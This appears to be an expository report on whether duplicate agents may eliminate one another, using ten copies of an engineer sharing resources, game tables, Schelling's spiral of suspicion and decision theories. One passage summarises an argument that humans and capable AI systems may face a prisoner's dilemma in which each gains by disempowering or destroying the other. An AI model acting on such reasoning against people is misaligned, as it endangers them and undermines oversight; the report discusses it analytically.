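# Eliminating copies of oneself: rivalry, consent and what counts as acting on another person

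## What are duplicate agents, and what do they have in common?

A duplicate agent, or copy, is an agent that starts out with the same memories, character and values as another. Nobody has yet copied a person, and the idea comes mostly from philosophers, who use imagined cases to test beliefs about survival. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, traced one of these cases, the man who divides like an amoeba, to John Locke. A more practical version concerns whole brain emulations, which are software models that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, noted that emulations would be cheap to copy, and that deleting some copies would free computing power for others. Copies might therefore compete for the computing power they need to keep existing, and one might gain from another's deletion.

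Suppose Ruth, a bridge engineer, falls asleep in a clinic on Sunday night. A scanner records the state of every cell in her body, destroying the body, and by morning a second machine has built ten new bodies from the recording. Ten women wake in identical rooms. Each remembers lying down on Sunday, plans to go back to her half-finished bridge, is afraid of dying, and believes she is Ruth. After a few minutes, each opens her door and sees its number, from 1 to 10.

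Ruth as she was on Sunday is the ancestor: the single agent who existed before copying and from whom all the copies descend. A scanner could also leave the old body unharmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry imagines a machine of that sort, in which the original and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable boxes with the same apparent memories, and neither has any way of telling which one she is. It is simplest to keep the word "ancestor" for the agent before copying and to treat whoever wakes in the old body as one copy among the rest. (That leaves open whether she has the better claim to Ruth's flat.)

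Until the doors open, the ten women are synchronised copies. Their inputs and internal states are identical, so they think and do the same things. Real rooms would never be quite identical, so computers give a cleaner example. In a paper on duplicated brains, Nick Bostrom considers a program that contains both a mind and the virtual world around it. Two deterministic computers that run this program from the same starting point go through the same sequence of states in lockstep. They need no link between them to do this, and if one received a different input, they would diverge at once.

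The numbers on the doors are such an input. From then on the women are diverged copies, meaning copies whose experiences since copying have differed. The difference is tiny at first but may grow large. A year later they still share Ruth's childhood and training, but they may no longer share all of her opinions.

### Goals with the same wording

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Ruth wants a bridge finished on time, but would rather have it late than never. Utilities of 0 for never, 5 for late and 6 for on time represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 100. The gaps between the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain, because the theory ranks a gamble by its average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. With 0, 5 and 6, Ruth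 prefers a bridge that is certain to be late (5) to an even chance of getting it on time or never (3). With 0, 1 and 100, she prefers the gamble (50 against 1). The function only describes her preferences, and she need not think in numbers.

Copies have the same values, but their utility functions can differ because some goals refer to the person who holds them. Ruth wants the bridge to be built, and on Monday morning ten women want that same bridge built. She also wants to survive. All ten women share that wish, but each has it for herself, so Copy 3's wish isn't fulfilled if only Copy 7 survives.

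An impartial goal, such as "the bridge gets built", can be stated without "I", and every copy who has it wants the same state of the world. An indexical goal, such as "I survive", refers to whoever has it, so each copy wants something different even though the wording is the same. Skalse (2018) similarly argued in *Two agents can have the same source code* that agents with identical code can pursue different utility functions. Robert Miles explained in a reply that this happens because terms such as "me" in the code refer to the agent running it.

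We can write a goal as a function f(a, w), where a is the agent who has the goal and w is a state of the world. The utility function of copy number i is then U_i(w) = f(i, w). For the bridge, the value doesn't depend on a, so U_3 and U_7 are the same function. For survival, f(a, w) is 1 if a is alive in w and 0 if she is not. In a world where Copy 3 is alive and Copy 7 is dead, U_3 is 1 and U_7 is 0. The copies have exactly the same f, but each uses herself as a.

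Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry recounts that Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. For Thomas Nagel, a reason is agent-relative if its general form contains an essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. Suppose I ought to phone a friend. If the reason is that the call will make someone happy, it is neutral, and calling an equally unhappy stranger would do as well. If the reason is that the call will make *my friend* happy, it is relative. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* entry gives the simpler example that I am to care for my family and you for yours.

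A goal can sound indexical even when its reference to the agent is not essential. Suppose Ruth has a daughter, Anna. Each of the ten copies would say that she wants "my daughter" to do well, but they all mean Anna. "Anna does well" states the same goal without losing anything, so the goal is impartial among the copies. "I bring up my daughter" is not impartial, because ten women cannot each have Anna at home. "At least one of us survives" is impartial, although it is about survival.

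Ordinary people have goals of both kinds and seldom need to tell them apart. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) told a story in which one kind is met and the other is not. A traveller uses a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. The scanner leaves his body in place but damages his heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. The replica promises to care for the traveller's wife and children and to finish his book, which the replica can do just as well because he has all the drafts and intentions. The traveller is a little consoled. His family will have what he wanted for them and the book will exist, but he will still lose consciousness, whatever the replica achieves.

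Copying also changes what an indexical goal refers to, and the agent can foresee this. In a case from the discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, an egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before copying, the egoist hopes the copy will choose the 2 units, since both copies will be his future selves. The copy who chooses is also an egoist, and he takes the 1 unit because "me" now refers only to him, even though nobody has edited his values.

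A decision problem about copies is therefore incomplete until it specifies their goals. *Anthropic Decision Theory* is a technical report on choices by agents who do not know which of several copies or awakenings they are. It argues that the correct decision in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle depends on how much Sleeping Beauty considers the welfare of her other copies and on whether they have common goals.

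### One ancestor, several persons

People may do many things to themselves that they may not do to others. Ending Copy 7 looks like killing if Copy 3 and Copy 7 are two people, but if they were one person, it might be something like giving up part of one's own life.

Philosophers usually approach duplication through fission, the division of one person into two. Parfit, borrowing an example from David Wiggins, supposed that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a new body, and that both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have lived on with half their brain destroyed, so it seems that he would survive if only one transplant succeeded, and it would be strange if a second success meant that he died. He cannot be just one of the two people, since they start out exactly alike and nothing would make him one rather than the other. Nor can he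 be both, because they are different people, who might live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. Parfit concluded that he survives as two people without being either of them. This is possible because the relation that people care about when they hope to survive can hold between one person and two later people, whereas identity holds only between a thing and itself.

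He later called it Relation R. In the definition that Shulman quotes, it consists of psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that leads to an act, or a lasting character trait. It comes in degrees and fades with time. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten can still be continuous with the child she was, through the years between.

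Each of the ten women stands in Relation R to Ruth on Sunday, as closely as Ruth herself would on an ordinary Monday. It does not follow that they stand in it to one another. Parfit required a chain of continuity to run in one direction of time, so two copies of the same person are not continuous with each other. Copy 7 does not remember what happened in room 3, and she does not carry out plans that Copy 3 made there. In Shulman's terms, Ruth on Sunday has ten "copy-descendants", and Copy 3 on Monday has nine "copy-siblings". Someone might care a great deal about her copy-descendants and hardly at all about her copy-siblings.

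Other accounts of fission describe Ruth's case differently. David Lewis held that two people were there all along, sharing their early stages as two roads share a stretch before they fork. Parfit discussed this view in a reply. On the non-branching view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as the more common solution, a person continues only if exactly one later person is continuous with her, so Ruth ceases to exist and new people begin. These accounts disagree about what happened to Ruth but agree that more than one person exists after the division. Parfit did not find it absurd to say that one person is left, with several bodies and a divided mind, but he thought this view loses its point once the streams of thought stay apart and develop differently. By that reasoning, the case for counting copies as separate persons is weakest while they are synchronised and grows stronger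 as they diverge.

Copies can also be different people and still have something in common that matters morally. Parfit's traveller says of his replica on Mars that "he is one person, and I am another", since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Parfit nevertheless argued that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, which bears on how much anyone loses when a copy ends. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that related instances of a digital mind may have collective rights and responsibilities, for instance over a reputation or intellectual property. They compare this to the way we hold a person to account for what they did earlier in life. Copies may resemble each other more than a woman of sixty resembles herself at twenty.

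### Consent, and the ten copies' resources

If the copies are separate persons, they can owe each other duties, including the duty not to kill. Valid consent releases someone from a duty owed to the person who consents, who must be competent, informed and acting voluntarily. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to operate on her, but her twin sister's consent would not. Similarly, if Copy 3 consents to her own death, that does not release anyone from the duty not to kill Copy 7. It is harder to say whether Ruth could have consented on Sunday on behalf of all ten.

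In this report, a pool is a set of copies that depend on one limited stock of resources, and trimming is when someone permanently ends some copies in a pool while others continue. May a copy trim the pool, either to have more for herself or to serve a goal that all the copies share? And what counts as acting on another person without her consent? Copy 3 surely acts on Copy 7 if she stops Copy 7's heart. But Copy 3 also leaves less for Copy 7 whenever she uses the stock, and if every such effect required permission, no copy could eat without asking the other nine.

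In an invented example, the ten copies of Ruth share 100 units of resource a day, which might be food, money or, for emulations, computing time. The total stays the same however many copies there are. Each copy needs 8 units a day to keep running, whatever she does with her day, and her daily output is the square root of the units she has left. A copy who receives x units, where x is at least 8, therefore produces √(x − 8). The square root gives diminishing returns, so doubling her output takes four times as many units beyond the first 8. The example leaves open how the copies divide the stock and whether they care more about the bridge or about themselves.

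## When does one copy gain by eliminating another?

Suppose the ten copies of Ruth divide their 100 units equally and care only about the bridge. Each receives 10 units, uses 8 to stay alive and turns the other 2 into √2, or about 1.4, units of work a day. Together they produce about 14.1 units of work a day. A pool of n copies would produce n√(100/n − 8). Output is low when the pool is small because there are too few workers, and when it is large because upkeep uses nearly all the resources.

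| Copies | Units each | Output of each | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 14.1 |

Six copies produce the most. Total daily output for n copies is √(100n − 8n²), which peaks at n = 6.25, where half the stock goes on upkeep. Cutting the pool from ten copies to six would raise daily output by a quarter.

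All ten copies want this, including the four who would die. The goal is impartial, so Copy 7 has the same utility function as the others. She prefers a world where she is dead and six other copies are building to one where all ten are alive. By her own values, her death isn't a sacrifice, because the goal gives no weight to whether she is alive.

The result depends on the cost of upkeep. If staying alive cost nothing, n copies would produce 10√n, which is 31.6 for ten and 24.5 for six, and there would be no reason to remove anybody. Removing one copy out of ten helps the bridge only if upkeep is above about 5.3 units. It also matters that a living copy can't stop eating. If the clinic could pause four copies at no cost, the other six would produce the same 17.7 and nobody would have to die. (This might be possible for emulations.)

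Ruth wanted to live as well as to build, so her copies probably have mixed goals. Cutting the pool from ten copies to six adds 3.5 units of output a day. Suppose Copy 7 would give up more than that to stay alive. She still wants a pool of six, provided she is in it. If all ten feel this way, they agree that four should be eliminated but disagree about which four.

### Each copy for herself

Now suppose each copy has the indexical goal of producing as much as she can herself. She produces 1.4 in a pool of ten and 9.6 as the sole survivor, so she wants the other nine gone. This would be true even if upkeep were free, since she would produce 3.2 in a pool of ten and 10 alone. When the copies' goal is to build the bridge, eliminating one saves only her upkeep and loses the work she would have done, but a copy who cares only about her own output benefits from the victim's entire share.

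The first killing raises the killer's output only from 1.4 to 1.8, and the other eight survivors get the same increase without taking any risk, so each copy might prefer to leave the killing to someone else. But each death increases the gain from the next. The last two copies have the most to fear from each other, because killing the other would raise the survivor's output from 6.5 to 9.6.

So we can't tell whether copies that share a utility function will agree until we know what kind of goal the function describes. If their goal is the bridge, they would all vote for the same pool of six, but if each copy's goal is its own output, the ten copies want incompatible things.

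### Can copies face a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose Copy 3 and Copy 7 are the last two copies and each cares only about her own output. Tonight each must decide whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do. If only one attacks, she always succeeds. If both attack, each has an even chance of being the survivor. Each cell of the table gives Copy 3's expected output, then Copy 7's.

| | Copy 7 holds back | Copy 7 attacks |
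| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 3 holds back | 6.5, 6.5 | 0, 9.6 |
| Copy 3 attacks | 9.6, 0 | 4.8, 4.8 |

Copy 3 does better by attacking, whatever Copy 7 does. If Copy 7 holds back, Copy 3 gets 9.6 by attacking instead of 6.5, and if Copy 7 attacks, she gets 4.8 instead of 0. The same is true of Copy 7. If both attack for this reason, they expect 4.8 each, although they could have had 6.5 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An attack here is a defection, which means taking a gain for oneself at the expense of others when everyone would do better if all held back. Trimming for a purely impartial goal is not defection in this sense, because it leaves nobody worse off by her own ranking.

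Parfit (1984) gave three conditions under which such cases may arise: the agents have different aims, how well each achieves her aim depends partly on what the others do, and no agent's choice affects the choices of the others. The third condition may fail between copies who reason alike. Parfit thought that true two-person dilemmas were rare because people usually meet again and can repay each other. That reason does not apply to killing, since a dead sibling cannot repay anyone.

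Some people deny that copies could ever be in this position. They argue that nothing physical distinguishes me from my copy, so whenever my copy is happy I am happy too. We therefore get the same utility from every outcome, and two players with the same utilities cannot face a prisoner's dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone attack is the best outcome for the attacker and the worst for the victim. This can't happen if both players assign the same value to each outcome. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* worked this out for players who value a weighted sum of their own payoff and the other player's. If the weights are equal, both players value each outcome the same, and the dilemma disappears.

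The first premise fails because the copies are in different rooms, and one can eat while another starves. If the clinic sends all the food to room 3, one woman eats and nine go hungry, whatever any of them knows. Before the doors open, none of them can tell which room she is in, so each can expect a one in ten chance of food. Their expectations stop being equal when they see the numbers on the doors. The copies can also differ in happiness even though they have the same values.

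A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Yudkowsky complained that the usual story about two criminals asks readers to pretend they don't care about the other prisoner, which most people can't do. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma must already include any such concern, and Ruth's copies might care about each other a good deal. Suppose Copy 3 weights her own output by a and Copy 7's by 1 − a. Peace is then worth 6.5 to her and a successful surprise attack is worth 9.6a, so she gains by attacking a peaceful sibling only if a is above about 0.68. Moderately generous copies therefore don't face a prisoner's dilemma here, though copies can face one in other cases.

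### How copies with an impartial goal come to blows

Copies that care only about the bridge may still fail to bring about the best outcome, even though they seem to have nothing to fight about. Parfit showed that a theory that gives everyone common aims cannot direct them away from the best outcome, because if their acts together produce it, each must have done the best act available to her. He added that the theory may not direct them towards that outcome either, since the best act for each depends on what the others do.

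Trimming can go wrong in this way. Suppose Copy 3 and Copy 7 separately work out that six is the best number of copies, and each secretly arranges four deaths for midnight. Their common goal determines how many copies should die but not which ones, so Copy 3 chooses Copies 7 to 10 and Copy 7 chooses Copies 1 to 4. Only Copies 5 and 6 survive, and they produce 13.0, less than the original ten did.

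Different evidence can divide copies more deeply. MBlume's *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) describes two doctors who both want to save a village. One is more than 99% sure the disease is malaria, and the other is equally sure it is bird flu. The first can choose either 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 units of bird flu medicine, and the second can choose either 5,000 units of bird flu medicine or 10,000 units of malaria medicine. Each takes the 5,000 units he thinks will work, so the village gets 5,000 useful units whichever disease it has. It would have got 10,000 if both had chosen the other medicine.

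This is consistent with Parfit's result, because by "successfully following" a theory he meant doing what in fact best achieves its aims. The doctor with the wrong diagnosis thinks he is doing that but isn't, so Parfit's result gives no guarantee for agents who have false beliefs.

In Ruth's case, suppose Copy 3 has studied the riverbed and concluded that the bridge will collapse unless they move a pier. Copy 7 has tested the steel and concluded that the bridge will collapse if they move the pier. Both want the bridge to stand, and each now sees the other as a danger to it. Each might think that killing the other would save the bridge, even though neither wants the other's food.

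The obvious remedy is for them to compare notes. By Aumann's agreement theorem, roughly, rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Copies are unusually well placed to reach agreement because they did start from the same beliefs. But each must also be confident that the other is reasoning properly. In the discussion of the doctors, a commenter supposed that each doctor had strong evidence for his own diagnosis (99.5%) and equally strong but misleading evidence that his colleague was incompetent. Each doctor remains about 99.5% sure of his own diagnosis after hearing the other's. Both have reasoned correctly, though at least one has been very unlucky. For a copy, the corresponding evidence might be a rumour that the machine had damaged her sibling's brain.

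Values can also drift after copying. Copy 7 may spend a year among ferrymen and decide that the town needs a harbour more than a bridge. Experience may also make copies more selfish. A copy who goes hungry so that her sibling can eat remembers the hunger but not the meal, and may gradually become less willing to do it again.

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an extreme form of this as one possible design for a selfish agent. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If Ruth's copies were like this, each would care about all ten until the doors opened. Copy 3 would then see a 3, which none of the others had seen, and would care only about herself from then on.

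Drift can give copies a reason to eliminate each other even when upkeep is free. Ten loyal copies would produce 31.6 units of work on the bridge. If Copy 7 takes her tenth of the stock and works on the harbour instead, the bridge gets 28.5 units. If the other nine eliminate her and divide her share, it gets 30. The nine all have an impartial goal and agree with one another about everything, but they have a motive to kill her, and she has a similar motive to kill them.

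Cutting off her share would have the same effect on the bridge, and talking to her might reveal that she had a point about the harbour. But the others may be unable to check whether she still wants the bridge. Copy 7 can say that she does, but a copy who had drifted and feared for her life would say so too. She also knows Ruth's habits well enough to imitate her old self. Shulman suggested checking the loyalty of emulations through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. Only the first two would work on ten women in a clinic, and each of them would know roughly what Ruth would have put in the test.

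### The spiral of suspicion

Copies also inherit things that belonged to one person. Ruth had one passport, one flat and one daughter, and on Monday two of her copies might each expect to go home to them. Copy 3 finds herself thinking that life would be easier if Copy 7 did not exist, then realises that Copy 7 has the same mind and has probably had the same thought. Copy 7 must also have realised that Copy 3 has had this thought. Each may conclude that the other is about to attack in self-defence, and that she herself had better attack first.

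The economist Thomas Schelling studied this pattern between nuclear powers. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could each be driven to attack by fear of what the other feared. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) includes the same analysis, with the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling noted that the payoffs are the same for business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money. Copies who share a stock of resources are in much the same position.

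The spiral can threaten copies who would never attack a sibling they trusted. Suppose Copies 3 and 7 are again the last two, and each gives her own output a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4. Copy 3 values peace at 6.5 and a successful surprise attack at only 5.8, so she doesn't want to start a fight. But if Copy 7 is going to attack, Copy 3 expects 4.8 from attacking too and 3.8 from holding back. She therefore does better by attacking if she thinks Copy 7 is more than 43% likely to attack.

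In Schelling's basic model, suspicion either has no effect on what the players choose or makes war certain, rather than gradually raising the chance of attack. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack a value of h, being the victim of one −h, and an attack by both sides 0. Each player also has a fixed probability P of attacking when he should not, through irrationality or by mistake, and both players know both probabilities. Peace is stable if P is below 1 − h for each of them. With h at 0.5 and a 20% chance of an irrational attack on each side, both players still choose to hold back despite the danger. If one player's chance is 80%, the other must attack in self-defence, the first player knows this, and both attack.

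Copies who have only just diverged fit this model better than governments do. The model requires both players to know the probabilities, and Copy 3 can estimate how likely Copy 7 is to attack from how likely she is to attack herself. If she considered killing and put the idea aside, Copy 7 probably did the same, so the thought alone should not start a spiral. The estimate becomes less reliable as the copies diverge, and a copy who has lived apart from another for years may have little idea what the other would do.

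Schelling did find a way for fear to build up gradually, through imperfect alarms. A copy who sleeps badly and keeps a knife by the bed is more likely to detect a real attack, but also more likely to stab a sibling who means no harm. Her sibling notices the danger and starts keeping a knife too. Depending on the numbers, their fear may level off or keep growing. Both would benefit from agreeing to be less jumpy, but neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because it depends on how long each would wait before striking.

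The spiral is much harder to stop when the law recognises only one copy, and most of the danger then comes from the law itself. Suppose Copy 1 receives the passport, the flat and the daughter, while Copy 7 has no money and no legal protection, so that anyone may kill her. Copy 7 would gain very little from peace and a great deal from taking Copy 1's place. In Schelling's terms her h is above 1, and she would prefer to attack even if she were sure Copy 1 was harmless. Copy 1 can work this out, so she has a reason to strike first, however kind she is.

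### Public status and equal rights

One proposed remedy is to announce publicly that the copy exists and to give her the same rights. With rights, Copy 7 has a life of her own to lose, so peace is worth more to her. Publicity reduces what she would gain from a successful attack, because she can't quietly go home as Ruth if the neighbours know there were two of her and ask where the other one is.

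Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a similar remedy for rivalry between humans and highly capable AI systems. They argue that present law will probably leave the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They add that giving the AI systems legal rights could reduce the danger, but only if they are the right ones. The choice of rights matters for copies too. A right to a decent burial would not make Copy 7 less desperate, but an income and a legal identity might.

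Schelling's own remedies were more mechanical. A player can visibly reduce his ability to launch a surprise attack, which may benefit him as well as his opponent. Two distrustful partners can each put a padlock on the vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, copies could live in different towns and require both signatures for any withdrawal from their shared resources.

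Even if copies have equal rights, not everything can be divided between them. An article in The Escapist considers giving one duplicate all of the marital, parental and property rights, while the government gives the other new identity papers and help moving away. According to the article, this is simple, but it takes away rights that the second person had built up over a lifetime. Two copies could share custody of Anna, as divorced parents do. Ten copies, each of whom remembers being her only mother, would each have her for about five weeks a year.

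The protection also depends on how well it is enforced. If someone kills Copy 7, the police may never find out which of the nine suspects did it, because they all have the same face and DNA. Equal rights also do little about the disagreement between the two engineers over the pier. Copy 3 never wanted Copy 7's flat, and she still believes that Copy 7 will make the bridge collapse.

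## Does a copy that reasons as you do give you a reason to spare it?

Unlike strangers, two copies each know that the other thinks almost exactly as she does, even if no locks or legal rights protect them from each other. Suppose Copy 3 cares only about herself and would gain by killing Copy 7. Could their similarity still give her a reason not to do it?

Copies 3 and 7 are again the last two of the ten, and each cares only about maximizing her own output. Tonight each decides, alone in her room, whether to attack the other or spare her. As before, a lone attacker kills her victim and takes the whole stock. This time, if both attack, both survive but destroy half the stock. Each then has 25 units a day and produces √17, or about 4.1. Each cell lists Copy 3's output, then Copy 7's.

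| | Copy 7 spares | Copy 7 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 3 spares | 6.5, 6.5 | 0, 9.6 |
| Copy 3 attacks | 9.6, 0 | 4.1, 4.1 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs fall in the order that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry requires: 9.6 for a lone attack, 6.5 for peace, 4.1 for a fight and 0 for being the lone victim. Philosophers call it a twin prisoner's dilemma when the players are known to reason alike.

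### What a choice causes and what it reveals

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Copy 3 can't affect what happens in room 7. Attacking gains her 3.1 if Copy 7 spares her and 4.1 if Copy 7 attacks. She should therefore attack, however alike the two of them are. Copy 7 reasons the same way, so both attack and get 4.1 each.

Evidential decision theory advises her to choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. Her own choice is evidence about Copy 7's. Let p be the chance that the two choose alike, and suppose it is the same whichever act Copy 3 chooses. Her expected outputs are then:

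- sparing: 6.5p + 0(1 − p) = 6.5p
- attacking: 4.1p + 9.6(1 − p) = 9.6 − 5.5p

Sparing is better when 6.5p is greater than 9.6 − 5.5p, which is when p is above 9.6/12, or 0.8. If p is 0.9, she expects 5.85 from sparing and 4.65 from attacking. If p is 0.7, she expects 4.55 from sparing and 5.75 from attacking, so even an evidential theorist would attack.

The case for sparing depends on how much Copy 3's own choice changes her confidence about what Copy 7 will do, so it isn't enough that copies usually act alike. Suppose each copy attacks nine times in ten, independently of the other. They choose alike 82% of the time, but only because each usually attacks. If Copy 3 spares Copy 7, the chance that Copy 7 spares her is still only 10%. If a is the chance that Copy 7 spares Copy 3 given that Copy 3 spares, and b is the chance that Copy 7 attacks given that Copy 3 attacks, then sparing is better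 for Copy 3 when 6.5a + 5.5b is above 9.6.

We can learn little from real people about what these chances would be for copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which real twins cooperated more often than strangers, though nobody seems to think they did so by this reasoning. Copies made yesterday should be more alike than twins. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld expects especially strong correlations between emulations that shared all their experiences until recently. He notes that somebody could run the experiment with emulations, for instance by making 19 copies of one and having them all play a donation game.

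### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If two schoolchildren on opposite sides of America divide 507 by 13 correctly, both get 39, though neither has influenced the other. Similarly, if reason determines what to do in the dilemma, every rational player must reach the same answer. Players who see this can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and everyone does better if all cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason in this way and rely on one another to do so.

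He tried the problem on twenty friends. Each sent him one choice, which he played against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have got $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

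Two of the twenty picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. This shows that clever people may not see the problem Hofstadter's way, but it doesn't refute his argument, which concerns players who rely on each other's reasoning. Some of the cooperators also had other motives. One told Hofstadter he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

Copies have better grounds for relying on each other than Hofstadter's friends had, but their likeness can also make a small doubt grow. Hofstadter discusses a game in which twenty people get $1,000 each if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. A player who wavers slightly may realise that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her a stronger reason to press, and the others can work this out as well. Similarly, if Copy 3 hesitates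 to spare Copy 7, she could infer that Copy 7 is probably hesitating too, which would give her a stronger reason to eliminate Copy 7.

Two superrational copies should spare each other with certainty rather than leave the matter to chance. If each independently spares the other with the same probability s, each copy's expected payoff is 4.1 + 1.4s + s², which rises with s to a maximum of 6.5 at s = 1.

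### The link with Newcomb's problem

The dispute has the same form as an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box because people who do so usually find the million, while causal theorists take both because the contents are already fixed.

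Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the $1,000. The other prisoner takes the place of the predictor, because a good way to predict what I will do is to watch a replica of me in the same situation. Another person in my situation is a replica of sorts, though perhaps a poor one. Nobody has to make a prediction, and the replica may choose before, after or at the same time as I do. In our case, Copy 7's choice serves as a prediction of Copy 3's.

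The replica can be a very poor one. Lewis showed that the two theories disagree whenever the prediction's average reliability is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, that threshold is 0.5005. The copies need a reliability of 0.80 because attacking is a much bigger temptation. A lone attacker raises her output from 6.5 to 9.6, whereas Lewis's prisoner adds a thousand dollars to a million. His formula also applies only if taking the thousand adds the same amount whatever the other prisoner does, but attacking adds 3.1 if the other copy doesn't attack and 4.1 if she does.

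Woodward (2006) rejects the comparison with Newcomb's problem in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. The break-even point for the copies doesn't depend on that comparison, since we derived it from the payoffs and probabilities alone.

Lewis was a causal theorist, and he thought it rational to defect even against a partner who is certain to choose as you do, because your choice does not affect whether your partner defects, and you do better by defecting either way. Suppose a friend of Copy 3's can see into room 7 and knows what Copy 7 has decided. Whatever Copy 7's decision is, she will hope that Copy 3 attacks.

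The obvious objection to causal reasoning is that causal reasoners end up with 4.1 each, while evidential reasoners end up with 6.5. A causal theorist can reply that Copy 3 never had the chance to get 6.5, because her sibling was going to attack and she could get only 4.1 or 0. On this view, two evidential copies do better because each is lucky to face a peaceful sibling, and each gives up a further 3.1 by not attacking. I know of no neutral way to settle this, because one side compares the acts available to a copy in her actual situation, and the other compares what happens to copies who reason in different ways.

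Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and argued that it is as good as real causation for guaranteeing that something happens. The argument is strongest for synchronised copies. If a sibling is 85% likely to choose as Copy 3 does, her choice doesn't guarantee the sibling's, although under evidential theory she should still choose to spare.

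### Choosing for everyone who runs the same reasoning

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) keep the causal theorist's interest in what depends on a choice but change what the agent is choosing. The agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results, given that everyone who computes the same function gets the same output. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if they are on opposite sides of the world. Similarly, if Copy 3 imagines her reasoning ending in "attack", she must imagine Copy 7's reasoning ending there too, so she spares Copy 7.

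Evidential theory gives the same advice, but it can differ from functional theory when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theory, at least in its simple form, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal theory recommends smoking if they enjoy it, and so does functional theory, because the lesion doesn't compute their decision. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that evidential theorists can reply with the "tickle defence", on which someone who notices her craving can smoke, because the craving has already given her any evidence that smoking would. The same defence would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, a copy who had already noticed that she was inclined to attack might learn little more about her sibling from actually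 choosing.

The source of the correlation matters for Ruth's copies because they share much more than their reasoning. Suppose the machine sometimes gives a whole batch of bodies an overactive adrenal gland, and copies with this fault tend to attack regardless of what they have concluded. Copy 3 might find that siblings choose alike 85% of the time, but that the fault causes much of this similarity. Under simple evidential theory, the 85% is enough. On the functional view, she should count only the similarity that comes from shared reasoning, which might be below 0.80.

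*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests a way for the theory to treat copies whose reasoning is only similar. The paper takes two players whose decisions are 80% correlated and supposes that, if one decides to cooperate, the other cooperates with probability 0.8. With our payoffs, sparing and attacking would then both be worth about 5.2, so a correlation of 80% is almost exactly the break-even point. A functional theorist defects like anyone else if her opponent doesn't share her decision function at all.

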